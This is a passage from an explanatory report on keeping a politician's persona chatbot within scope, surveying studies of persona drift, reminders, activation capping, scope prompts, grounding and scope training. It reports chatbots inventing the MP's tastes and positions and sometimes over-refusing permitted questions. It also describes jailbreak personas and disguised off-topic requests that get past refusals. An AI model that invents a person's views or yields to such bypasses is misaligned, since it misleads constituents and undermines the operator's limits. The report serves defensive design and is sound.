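To avoid that problem, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave every model the same prepared user messages. They had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, from four families play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and others were series of ordinary requests, such as for travel plans and recipes.

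Another AI model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fitted the character's background, matched the character's style and avoided references to being an AI. All three ratings fell over time. In the conversations made up of ordinary requests, they were significantly lower by round 7 and did not recover. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds.

The characters faded towards the model's default behaviour. On personality tests, their replies moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished the two, such as Gaston's boasts about fighting, and found 41% fewer in the last round than at the start. The characters faded less in larger models, but they faded significantly even in the largest.

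These results count against the simplest form of the attention theory. Even the longest conversations were no more than about three-quarters of the length a model could take in, so the persona instruction had not been cut off. In conversations of the same length, the persona also faded by different amounts depending on whether they were interviews or ordinary requests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues still think that accumulated text may dilute the persona description, but evidently the content of that text matters too.

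The ratings are somewhat uncertain. When one of the researchers rated a sample of the replies, agreement with the AI rater was substantial overall but only slight for general instructions. The conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection, so the decline by round 7 is more relevant to an MP's chatbot than the results in round 100.

### The default assistant drifts too

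Lu and colleagues found movement in the other direction. They gave their three models no persona and had one of three other AIs play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked the model's position on the Assistant Axis. The models stayed close to their usual position during coding and writing but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models, whichever AI played the user.

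Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message rather than on where the model was before. The wording of that message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, questions about its inner life and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. If this is right, a chatbot that drifts when a constituent describes her loneliness should move most of the way back toward the assistant end when she returns to the subject of her broken boiler.

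In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to study the default assistant. They took a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, copied it at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They never added these questions to the original session, so one answer could not affect the next. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

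Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. On questions about coding, it was at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. For instance, a Claude model said it had no preferences after filler, but chose Python after the real session. Drift was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.38 for GPT-4o and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1, so a model's maker is a poor predictor of its drift. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, while GPT-6 hardly drifted.

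When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Automatically summarising earlier parts of the session to save space made almost no difference. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions produced similar shifts, so no particular exchange was responsible.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of only 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5. Five AI judges disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero, although they agreed on which models shifted more. Every model in the 23-model comparison read the same session with Claude, so the other companies' models may partly have been copying Claude's way of talking.

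### How both can be true

An assigned persona and the default assistant normally behave differently, so a conversation that makes one drift can keep the other stable. A request for a travel plan invites a helpful assistant's reply, which draws Lestat out of character but leaves the default assistant unchanged. Personal talk lets Lestat express his character, but it draws the default assistant away from its usual manner. This would explain why the model stayed in character longer in interviews, and why the default assistant was steadier when people gave it tasks.

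The subject of conversation can't explain all of the drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models questions written for each character about its experiences and expertise. The answers got worse as the conversation grew longer, and by about as much after interviews as after ordinary requests. Attention decay remains a possible cause.

The two studies of the default assistant measured different things, which may explain why coding kept the model in its default persona in one and shifted it in the other. Lu and colleagues looked at activations while the model was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues looked at the wording of its answers to personal questions afterwards. A model could behave like an ordinary assistant while it fixes code and still talk more freely about its tastes when asked later.

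### What drift would mean for a scope limit

The two movements would affect Thorley's chatbot differently. These are predictions from the studies, not measurements.

| Movement | Scope violations | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thorley's persona fades towards the default assistant | More likely, because a general assistant helps with poems and recipes | Fewer made-up tastes, but perhaps more general knowledge in place of her position |
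| The chatbot moves further from the default assistant | More likely if trained refusals weaken | More made-up tastes and memories |

In the first case, the chatbot might answer the biscuit question by saying that it is an AI and doesn't eat. That would prevent an invented answer, but it might then supply a recipe for shortbread. In the second case, if a lonely constituent talks about her childhood, the chatbot might respond by describing Thorley's. A conversation can drift in both ways, so the office cannot assume that its chatbot will become steadily safer or worse.

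Luz de Araujo and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues did not count scope violations or invented answers turn by turn, though their methods would suit the task. The interviews in *Persistent Personas?* include questions about favourite foods and childhood memories, and the ordinary requests include one for a shortbread recipe. Thorley's chatbot would usually have to invent answers to those interview questions, and giving the recipe would violate its scope. But the researchers had instructed their characters to engage with users' questions and had set no scope, so they had no reason to count such replies as failures.

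*CONTEXTECHO* is more relevant here because its questions ask about favourite books and music. Among six models from different companies, the average gap on questions about preferences was 0.42 points, which suggests that models express tastes more readily after a long session. However, the judge scored how much each reply sounded like an assistant, not whether its claims were supported, and the models were not playing a real person.

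Thorley's office could adapt the copying method by taking several ordinary conversations about housing repairs, copying each one after 0, 5, 10 and 20 turns, and asking every copy about biscuits, Mill Road, the fare cap and a poem. Gradual drift would show up as a steady change in the rates, while an early shift would show up as a jump between 0 and 5 turns. If the chatbot already invents answers to most undocumented questions at turn 0, drift is the lesser problem.

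That may well have been true of AI Mark. Its potato, entrance song and drag name all came within a single hour-long test. Drift isn't needed to explain these answers, though we cannot rule it out, because an hour leaves time for some drift and PoliticsHome doesn't give the order of the questions. In *CHARM*, models gave answers that their characters could not have known, even without a long conversation beforehand. A chatbot that imitates a typical MP can name an entrance song the first time someone asks, so restarting the conversation every ten messages would not have prevented such an answer.

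### When the software drops the persona

A persona can also disappear because of a software fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a February 2026 incident involving Paul, a personal agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. The software regularly sent Paul automated messages to check whether anything needed doing. After several of these checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and told its user that it could not message him on Discord, where they were talking.

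The agent lost its persona because the software running it added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but left it out on every later turn. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, although the conversation history remained intact. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks had displaced the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt throughout, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

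He then compared sessions with and without the fault. A failure meant that the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the channel it was using, or gave a human the reply meant for an automated check.

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 automated checks | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 automated checks | 37 of 40 |
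| Missing, then restored for the test message | Automated checks | 0 of 10 |

One automated check was enough to make the agent treat Paul as someone else, and 15 checks were no more likely to do so. This never happened in 20 sessions where the agent had just had a conversation with a human that included many details about Paul. The conversation history could maintain the persona for a while, but a single impersonal exchange could end that. The human and automated exchanges differed in both content and sender, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

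The loss was sometimes hard to notice. When the user contradicted the agent, it returned to normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. In two follow-up experiments, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt. He revised his categories for these replies after the raters disagreed, but the difference was also large under the original categories. These results come from one model and one set of software, and a later version of that software has fixed the fault.

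For an MP's chatbot, a fault like this would do more harm than drift. Thorley's system prompt contains her persona, the list of permitted subjects and the instruction to abstain when no source answers the question. Without the prompt, the chatbot would lose all three at once but might still reply in her voice. Reading transcripts, as Sewards did, might therefore not reveal the fault. The office can have its supplier record the full text sent to the model on every turn and check that it includes the instructions.

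### Reminders and their timing

The simplest remedy for drift is to repeat the persona instruction during the conversation. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model was losing the traits the prompt had assigned.

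Some reminders repeated the full persona description, and others were two sentences telling the model to remember it. The software sent them on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved far enough from its starting value. In a fifth version, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the starting scores and wrote a specific correction, such as an instruction to show more of a symptom that had faded.

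| Reminder | Average score at first check | Average score at last check | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, when drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

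Every kind of reminder helped, but none stopped the decline. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence version. Sending reminders only after drift was detected worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, and typically took three to five reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. An office can therefore send reminders at regular intervals without monitoring for drift.

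The 87% figure covers only the period after the second check, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections and by 19.9 without any reminder, so the corrections reduced the decline by about 61%. The model that wrote the corrections was also given ratings on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure success. Its corrections were therefore tailored to those items, and the corrected model may have improved less in ways the scale doesn't cover.

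Each reminder applied only to the next reply, and the benefit faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across intervals without one, though the second figure includes the early fall before any reminder. Sending five reminders instead of three made the decline slightly smaller. These results suggest placing a reminder before every reply, which adds little to the prompt if it is only a sentence or two.

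For Thorley's office, the reminder's content probably matters more than its timing. Leins and colleagues wanted their student to stay in character, but a chatbot can stay in character while inventing a favourite biscuit. Reminding it to speak more like Thorley could even encourage such answers. A better reminder would restate the limits, for example: "Discuss only transport, housing and constituency business. If the file contains no statement by Anna on the point, say so."

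Ding and colleagues tested a reminder closer to this. In about 78 tokens, it told the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a properly formatted answer. With the reminder, nearly all the models scored close to the top for sounding like an assistant. But it also raised the scores of models that had barely shifted, and on several other formatting tasks it worked no better than an insertion that didn't mention the persona. Reminders seem to make models more careful in general, which an office would welcome, but their wording may matter less than it appears to.

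Some apparent drift comes from how testers set up conversations between two chatbots. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated clients talking to an adviser and relabelled the history to distinguish each chatbot's own messages from its partner's. This reduced persona drift in all three models they tested. An office that uses a second chatbot to play constituents should check these labels before concluding that its own chatbot is drifting.

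### Limits on activations

Developers with access to a model's internals can restrict its activations directly. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it. They call this activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis scaled to a length of one and *τ* is the minimum, the rule is

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(position of *h* on *v* − *τ*, 0)

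If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the bracket is −2, and the rule moves the activations 2 units towards the assistant. If the model is at 6, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Unlike constant steering, the method doesn't change the activations while the model behaves normally.

The researchers tested capping on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona to get round its refusals. Without a cap, such prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose the capping settings by comparing many options on these same measures, so performance on other tasks could be somewhat worse.

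Capping is meant to keep the model close to the default assistant, which makes it awkward for a persona chatbot. The minimum that worked best was about the assistant's average position. A chatbot that speaks as Thorley may need to be below that, and pulling it up could make it stop speaking as her. That might be acceptable if the chatbot only answers questions about her in the third person. Steering the model away from the assistant produced invented biographies, so a cap might well reduce them, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

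Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, a different internal limit. According to Leins and colleagues, it guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of the model's attention, however long the conversation gets. It would protect Thorley's scope and abstention rules as well as her persona, which makes it a better fit for her office's problem. But it too requires control of the model's internals, so the company that runs the model would have to provide it.

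### Training over many turns

Preference training often compares single replies, so it does little to reward consistency over a whole conversation. In 2025 Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained models over many turns and rewarded them for staying consistent with their persona. Leins and colleagues report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Training can therefore reduce drift as well as cause it, though few MPs' offices could afford to train a model this way themselves.

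Such training also depends on how the reward measures consistency. If it measures only whether the chatbot's replies agree with one another and with a short description of Thorley, it doesn't penalize an invented answer as long as the chatbot sticks to it. A chatbot that named chocolate digestives at turn 3 and again at turn 30 would receive the full reward, while one that corrected itself and admitted that it had no information would receive less.

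## Restricting scope with instructions and approved documents

Few MPs' offices can retrain a model or adjust its activations, but any office can edit a system prompt and choose what goes into the persona file. Anna Thorley's office would probably start with those two steps.

### Bans, permissions and a rule for silence

A prompt can list forbidden subjects or permitted ones. A prompt built on bans might read:

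> You speak as Anna Thorley MP. Do not discuss religion, foreign leaders, other MPs or Anna's family. Do not write speeches, poems or jokes. Politely decline any request that breaks these rules.

A prompt built on permissions might read:

> You speak as Anna Thorley MP. Discuss only transport, housing and constituency business. Politely decline everything else.

The biscuit question gets past the bans because nobody thought to forbid biscuits. The office could add biscuits to the list of bans, but users would soon find another trivial subject, as reporters did with AI Mark. The list of permissions excludes the question because biscuits aren't on it.

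The question about a bus lane on Mill Road gets past both prompts, because transport is a permitted subject. To stop the chatbot from inventing a position, the office needs a rule for silence:

> State a view, taste or fact about Anna only if the file contains it. Do not guess her position from her other positions. If the file contains nothing on the point, reply: "I don't have a statement from Anna on that. Shall I pass your question to her office?"

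| Question | Bans | Permissions | Permissions plus the silence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 fare cap | Answer from her speech | Answer from her speech | Answer from her speech |
| Bus lane on Mill Road | Answer, probably invented | Answer, probably invented | Abstain |
| Favourite biscuit | Answer, probably invented | Decline | Decline |

The sample refusal mentions only what information the chatbot has. "Anna has no position on that" would be a claim about Thorley that could be false, like DonBot's statement that Don Beyer had endorsed nobody for president.

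A rule against invention can also miss its target. *PVDetector* (2026), a study of attacks on single-purpose chatbots, includes a prompt for a travel planner. It combines permitted subjects, banned subjects and an order to refuse disguised questions, then forbids the chatbot to speculate or fabricate "outside your domain". In Thorley's prompt, that wording would cover biscuits but not bus lanes. (It also calls the travel planner a "culinary assistant", apparently a leftover from a recipe chatbot's prompt, so proofreading helps too.)

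### How well a single-purpose chatbot keeps to its job

Lei and colleagues gave their 21 chatbots much fuller prompts than these. Their off-topic requests were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style test. They then had a Llama model rewrite each question to look like part of the chatbot's job. For Thorley's chatbot, a virology question might be reworded as a query about a tenant's medical form. The table gives the English-language results for six commercial models.

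| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These figures measure how often the models declined questions outside their scope and how often they wrongly refused questions within it, but not how often they invented answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them did well, though Lei and colleagues still got Claude Opus 4.1 to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further.

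In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini, the model behind AI Mark, refused more than a third of the questions it was meant to answer. This fits reporters' complaints about AI Mark's refusals on policy. But the model also refused nearly all plain off-topic questions, while AI Mark wrote a dating profile. AI Mark's prompt may have been looser. The off-topic questions in the tests were also all exam questions, such as those on virology, which may be easier for a model to recognise as off-topic than questions about the person it is playing.

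Once a chatbot has answered one off-topic question, it can become less likely to refuse others. In a follow-up test with a human resources chatbot, Lei and colleagues first asked a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to answer, then asked other off-topic questions. After the lapse, Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Gemma 3 27B still refused almost every plain question but refused far fewer disguised ones. Thorley's office should therefore test its chatbot after a mistake as well as in a fresh conversation.

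### Better judgement or more refusals

More detailed prompts often help. When Lei and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only the opening paragraph of each prompt, it refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. With the first six of eight paragraphs, it refused 85% and still accepted 97% of in-scope questions. With all eight, refusals fell to 71%. Even with the best version, it refused only 5% of disguised questions. The researchers always added the paragraphs in the same order, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of content. Still, the results suggest that the short prompts for Thorley would need more detail.

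A stricter prompt can increase refusals because the model gets better at telling requests apart, or because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used two formulas to separate these effects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower c means it is more likely to refuse both.

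The tests covered 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The average c was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and c was lower for every model with the refusal prompts. The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent. Stating the rules more explicitly also made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve d′.

If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, while c falls from 0.55 to 0.30, refusals of harmful requests rise from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Mark Sewards described much the same trade-off when he tightened AI Mark's limits.

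The comparison is limited because models learn about harm in training but can learn Thorley's permitted subjects only from her office. The first clear description of her scope should therefore improve their judgement, and Llama's rise from 18% to 85%, with little loss of in-scope answers, suggests that it does. Another limit is that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three most advanced models on no more than 30 requests each.

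### Reminders after the user's message

Lei and colleagues also tried ending the user's message with a reminder to forget the text above and "focus on the system prompt". This reminder was meant to counter a single misleading request, unlike the reminders against drift. In the table, the arrows run from the result without the reminder to the result with it. The last column applies Gupta and Tanwisuth's formula to Lei and colleagues' figures, with disguised off-topic questions in place of harmful requests and in-scope questions in place of harmless ones.

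| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Disguised off-topic questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 0.9 → 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 0.3 → 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% | −0.3 → 0.2 |

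The reminder made Llama and Qwen much better at distinguishing legitimate questions from those they should refuse. It mostly made GPT-5 and Flash-Lite more likely to refuse questions of either kind, and Flash-Lite refused 43% of legitimate questions when given the reminder. Gemma could hardly distinguish the two kinds with or without it.

Another reminder was for the model to rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding, which removes some of the disguise. With it, Flash-Lite accepted 81.9% of in-scope questions and refused 70.6% of disguised ones, a more useful balance. But Llama refused only 37.1% of disguised questions, so the best wording depends on the model.

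The effect of a reminder about the system prompt can also depend on the language. The reminder slightly raised the share of in-scope questions that Mistral 24B accepted in English, but cut it from 67% to 19% in Hindi. An office whose constituents write in several languages should test its chatbot in each one.

### When the user asks for something else

A constituent may tell the chatbot to ignore its limits. AI companies train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested this in 32 model set-ups, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, five times each. On average, the models followed the operator's rule in 84.6% of conflicts with a user.

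They did better on rules about subject matter, averaging 93.8% across four kinds of topic and stance rule. Lists of permitted topics scored 97.1% and rules against disparaging someone scored 96.4%, so bans on particular topics and on competitors averaged about 91%. This slightly favours permissions over bans, but the requests differed, so it isn't a controlled comparison.

These results look better than Lei and colleagues' rates for disguised questions, partly because the tests differ. Some users in *IH-Benchmark* asked openly for a forbidden reply and others sought it indirectly, but each had only one message. The models succeeded on 96.6% of requests that fit the operator's rules, so they weren't refusing everything. The benchmark measures whether models decline requests outside their scope, but not how often a persona chatbot invents its subject's views.

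McCauley and colleagues also compared three levels of wording across many kinds of rule:

| Wording | Average success |
|---|---|
| States the rule | 78.3% |
| Adds an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, and closes some loopholes | 93.2% |
| Also prescribes the exact refusal | 85.0% |

The fall in the last row may not mean that more chatbots broke the original rule, because to pass, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, and some of those failures could have been refusals in its own words. Thorley's office can accept such refusals, provided they don't make a claim about her.

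Not every model gives the operator priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some tended to follow the operator, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference who gave the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. The researchers altered its activations and raised the rate at which it followed the operator from 13% to 53% on the four conflicts they tried. An office choosing a small open model should check whether it favors the operator before working on the prompt.

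Automated grading could hide the problem. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges comparing two replies tended to prefer the one that obeyed the user and broke the operator's rule. Most judges did worse than random guessing on a set of such conflicts. If Thorley's office uses an AI judge to score its tests, someone should check a sample of the scores by hand. Training models on such judgements could also make them less likely to follow the operator's rules, though the finding doesn't show this has happened.

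### Answering only from the file

Grounding is meant to deal with invented answers directly. In Thorley's case it would work like this:

1. The office splits the persona file into short passages.
2. When a question arrives, search software ranks the passages by shared words or similar meaning.
3. The software gives the model the top few passages along with the question.
4. The prompt tells the model to answer only from those passages.
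5. If no passage contains the answer, the prompt tells the model to abstain.

The search finds Thorley's speech on the fare cap, and the model reports it. No passage answers the question about Mill Road, but the software still returns the closest matches, probably with the same speech first. Unless the model detects that the answer is missing, it may treat the speech as support for the lane, or report the speech correctly and then add an unsupported sentence about bus lanes.

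Steps 4 and 5 are only instructions, so grounding depends on whether the model follows them, just as a list of subjects does. Campaign vendors who promise an agent will discuss only approved material rely on these steps, perhaps with a second check.

### Related documents that don't contain the answer

In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this weakness from 2,000 news articles published in 2024. For each article, they had a model list the main claims, hid some of them and had the model guess what was missing. They discarded guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. One question was how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him, but its article covers only current injuries. The team calls such questions out-of-scope, although, like the Mill Road question, they are on the article's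 subject.

They then searched all 2,000 articles with each question. Depending on the search software, the related but useless article came first for 46–56% of questions and was in the top ten for 75–85%. Thorley's file contains far fewer documents on each subject, so her chatbot would probably receive an irrelevant speech about buses even more often.

Next, they gave models the question and its article with one of three prompts. The basic prompt told the model to answer from the document. Another added two sample questions with suitable responses. The last told the model to reason step by step and to state explicitly if the document didn't contain the answer. The table shows how often four of the six models responded that there was no answer.

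| Model | Basic prompt | Two examples | Reasoning and an explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the last prompt's success with larger models to step-by-step reasoning. But it was also the only prompt with an explicit rule about when to stay silent, so that rule may explain much of its success. Sample refusals helped every model, GPT-3.5 the most.

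The remaining share approximates how often a chatbot invents answers to on-topic questions that its documents don't cover. A chatbot that scores 92% would still answer about 40 of 500 such questions. An AI judge did the scoring, but it matched human labels on 98% of a small sample. It failed any reply that attempted an answer, even if the reply admitted elsewhere that the information was missing. That is the right standard for a politician's chatbot, because personas in Kaate and colleagues' experiment often did both.

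Peng and colleagues also trained small programs to detect unanswerable questions from three models' internal numbers. The programs did this better than the models did when asked directly. So a model may contain the information it needs to abstain but fail to use it. *CHARM* found something similar with characters' knowledge.

These results are from 2024, and newer models probably do better. The test only covers questions that the documents don't answer. To check whether the chatbot refuses too often, an office would have to test the same prompt with questions that the documents do answer.

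### Checking each claim in a draft

Instead of relying on the model to abstain, software can check its draft. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, developed such a method, called RoleFact, for characters from films and plays. A model writes a reply using a character description and retrieved scenes, then splits it into single claims. It keeps every claim that the scenes support. For each of the others, it asks itself several times whether the story supports the claim, and keeps the claim if

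number of "yes" answers ÷ number of times asked ≥ confidence threshold

The researchers set the threshold at 0.6. The model then rewrites the reply without the claims that failed.

RoleFact raised factual precision, the share of claims that the story supports, from 0.61 to 0.72 on adversarial questions. These were designed to confuse the character, for example by asking Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. The abstract reports the rise of 11 percentage points as a relative gain of 18%. The method also reduced temporal hallucination, in which characters mention events that haven't happened yet in their story. In interviews about particular scenes, such claims fell by 44%, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. Both results come from GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

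Factual precision is the share of individual claims that are supported, so it makes results look better than the rate of invented answers, which counts whole replies. If a reply contains five claims and each has an independent 72% chance of being supported, the reply has only a 19% chance of containing no invented claims.

The confidence check could be harmful when the chatbot plays a real politician. Suppose the draft claims that Thorley has long backed a bus lane on Mill Road. Her file doesn't support the claim, so the software queries the model five times about whether her record does. If the model treats her as a typical supporter of public transport, it may answer yes four times. That gives a score of 0.8, and the invented position stays in the draft. The model may have learned a film's story from its training data, but it can't have learned an opinion that was never recorded.

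Thorley's office should therefore drop the confidence check and keep only claims the file supports. Sadeq and colleagues tested a similar rule, which removed every claim the retrieved scenes didn't support. With GPT-3.5, the rule raised precision only to 0.65 and reduced the number of supported claims per reply from 3.8 to 2.8. It may have deleted true claims because the search had missed the relevant scene. Human raters also thought the replies sounded less like the character. Retrieving more scenes might not help, since retrieving more than five sometimes reduced precision.

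These drawbacks are serious for a chatbot playing a film character. An MP's office can more easily accept a plain, incomplete reply, because a constituent can still ask the office directly.

### When the passage itself is wrong

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) shows that telling a model when not to answer can work very well when information is missing and still fail when a document is wrong. Setiawan asked three small open models the same questions with different sets of passages. In one set, the passages were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. In another, one passage contained a false answer. For example, in a passage that identified the singer of a song, Setiawan replaced Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's.

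Models were told to abstain if they lacked information. They answered no more than 3% of the time when the answer was missing from the passages, but 41.6% of the time when a passage was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name. Asking the models to reason about the passages first made little difference.

The 3% is far better than the results in *ELOQ*, even though these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. One likely reason is that Setiawan's software made the model fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain". With this format, Llama answered less than 4% of the questions whose answers were missing, even without a rule telling it to abstain. The questions also had short factual answers, such as a name, which makes a missing answer easier to notice. A required field is easy to add to a persona chatbot, and the office could hide it from users, but tests are still needed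 to show whether it works as well for opinions.

Setiawan then had the model answer again from memory and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions it answered to 13.3%, but the model also abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. The study measured both errors, which correspond to invented answers and over-refusal. The check wouldn't help much with Thorley's views, because the model has little or no independent memory of them.

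*RefusalBench* (2025) suggests that larger models have trouble too. It altered answerable questions in 176 ways to make them unanswerable, for example by removing information or adding a false premise, and tested more than 30 models. When given several documents, even the most advanced models correctly identified the reason to refuse less than half the time. A model can also refuse for the wrong reason, so this figure doesn't measure how often models invent answers. The reason still affects the reply, because the chatbot should correct a false premise but only needs to admit a gap in the file.

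Even if no one has tampered with an MP's file, it might contain misleading material, such as an old speech against a policy she now supports or a press release that quotes an opponent's account of her views. A grounded chatbot could present either as her current position while following its instructions perfectly. The office can reduce this risk by dating every passage, naming its speaker and removing statements of views Thorley has since changed.

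## Restricting scope by training the model

Instructions and approved documents leave the model unchanged, so it still tends to invent answers whenever an instruction fails. Further training can weaken that tendency by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. Anna Thorley's office would need a supplier to do the training and would have to decide what it should teach. Most published methods teach a model to refuse off-topic requests, but few teach it to detect when the approved documents don't answer a permitted question.

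### Six ways to confine a model to its job

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared six methods on three small open models: Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a permitted job, such as judging whether a film review was favourable, and wanted it to refuse everything else. Training normally used 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 forbidden ones. The tests included kinds of request absent from training.

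- The system prompt named the permitted job and told the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The other methods kept this prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce a particular reply to each training request. This was the correct answer for permitted requests and "I cannot answer that" for forbidden ones.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, used two replies to each request. It made the answer more likely than the refusal for permitted requests, and the refusal more likely than the answer for forbidden ones.
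- A probe left the model unchanged. A small separate program read the model's activations and decided whether to accept the request.
- Circuit Breakers changed the activations that forbidden requests produce.
- The last method applied fine-tuning first and then Circuit Breakers.

Zou and colleagues developed Circuit Breakers in 2024 to stop harmful replies. The method trains the model to reduce two penalties:

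penalty on a permitted request = ‖new − old‖²

penalty on a forbidden request = max(0, cos(new, old))

Here "old" and "new" are the activations before and after training, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the old activations are (1, 0) and training moves them to (0.8, 0.6). On a permitted request, the penalty is 0.40, so training moves them back toward (1, 0). On a forbidden request, the penalty is 0.8, so training moves them further away, until they are at right angles to the old ones, for example at (0, 1).

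At that point the model can't continue normally and often repeats the same token. Yunis and colleagues counted this as a refusal. Thorley's office couldn't show constituents this broken text, so its software would have to detect it and replace it with a proper refusal.

### Why the variety of examples matters

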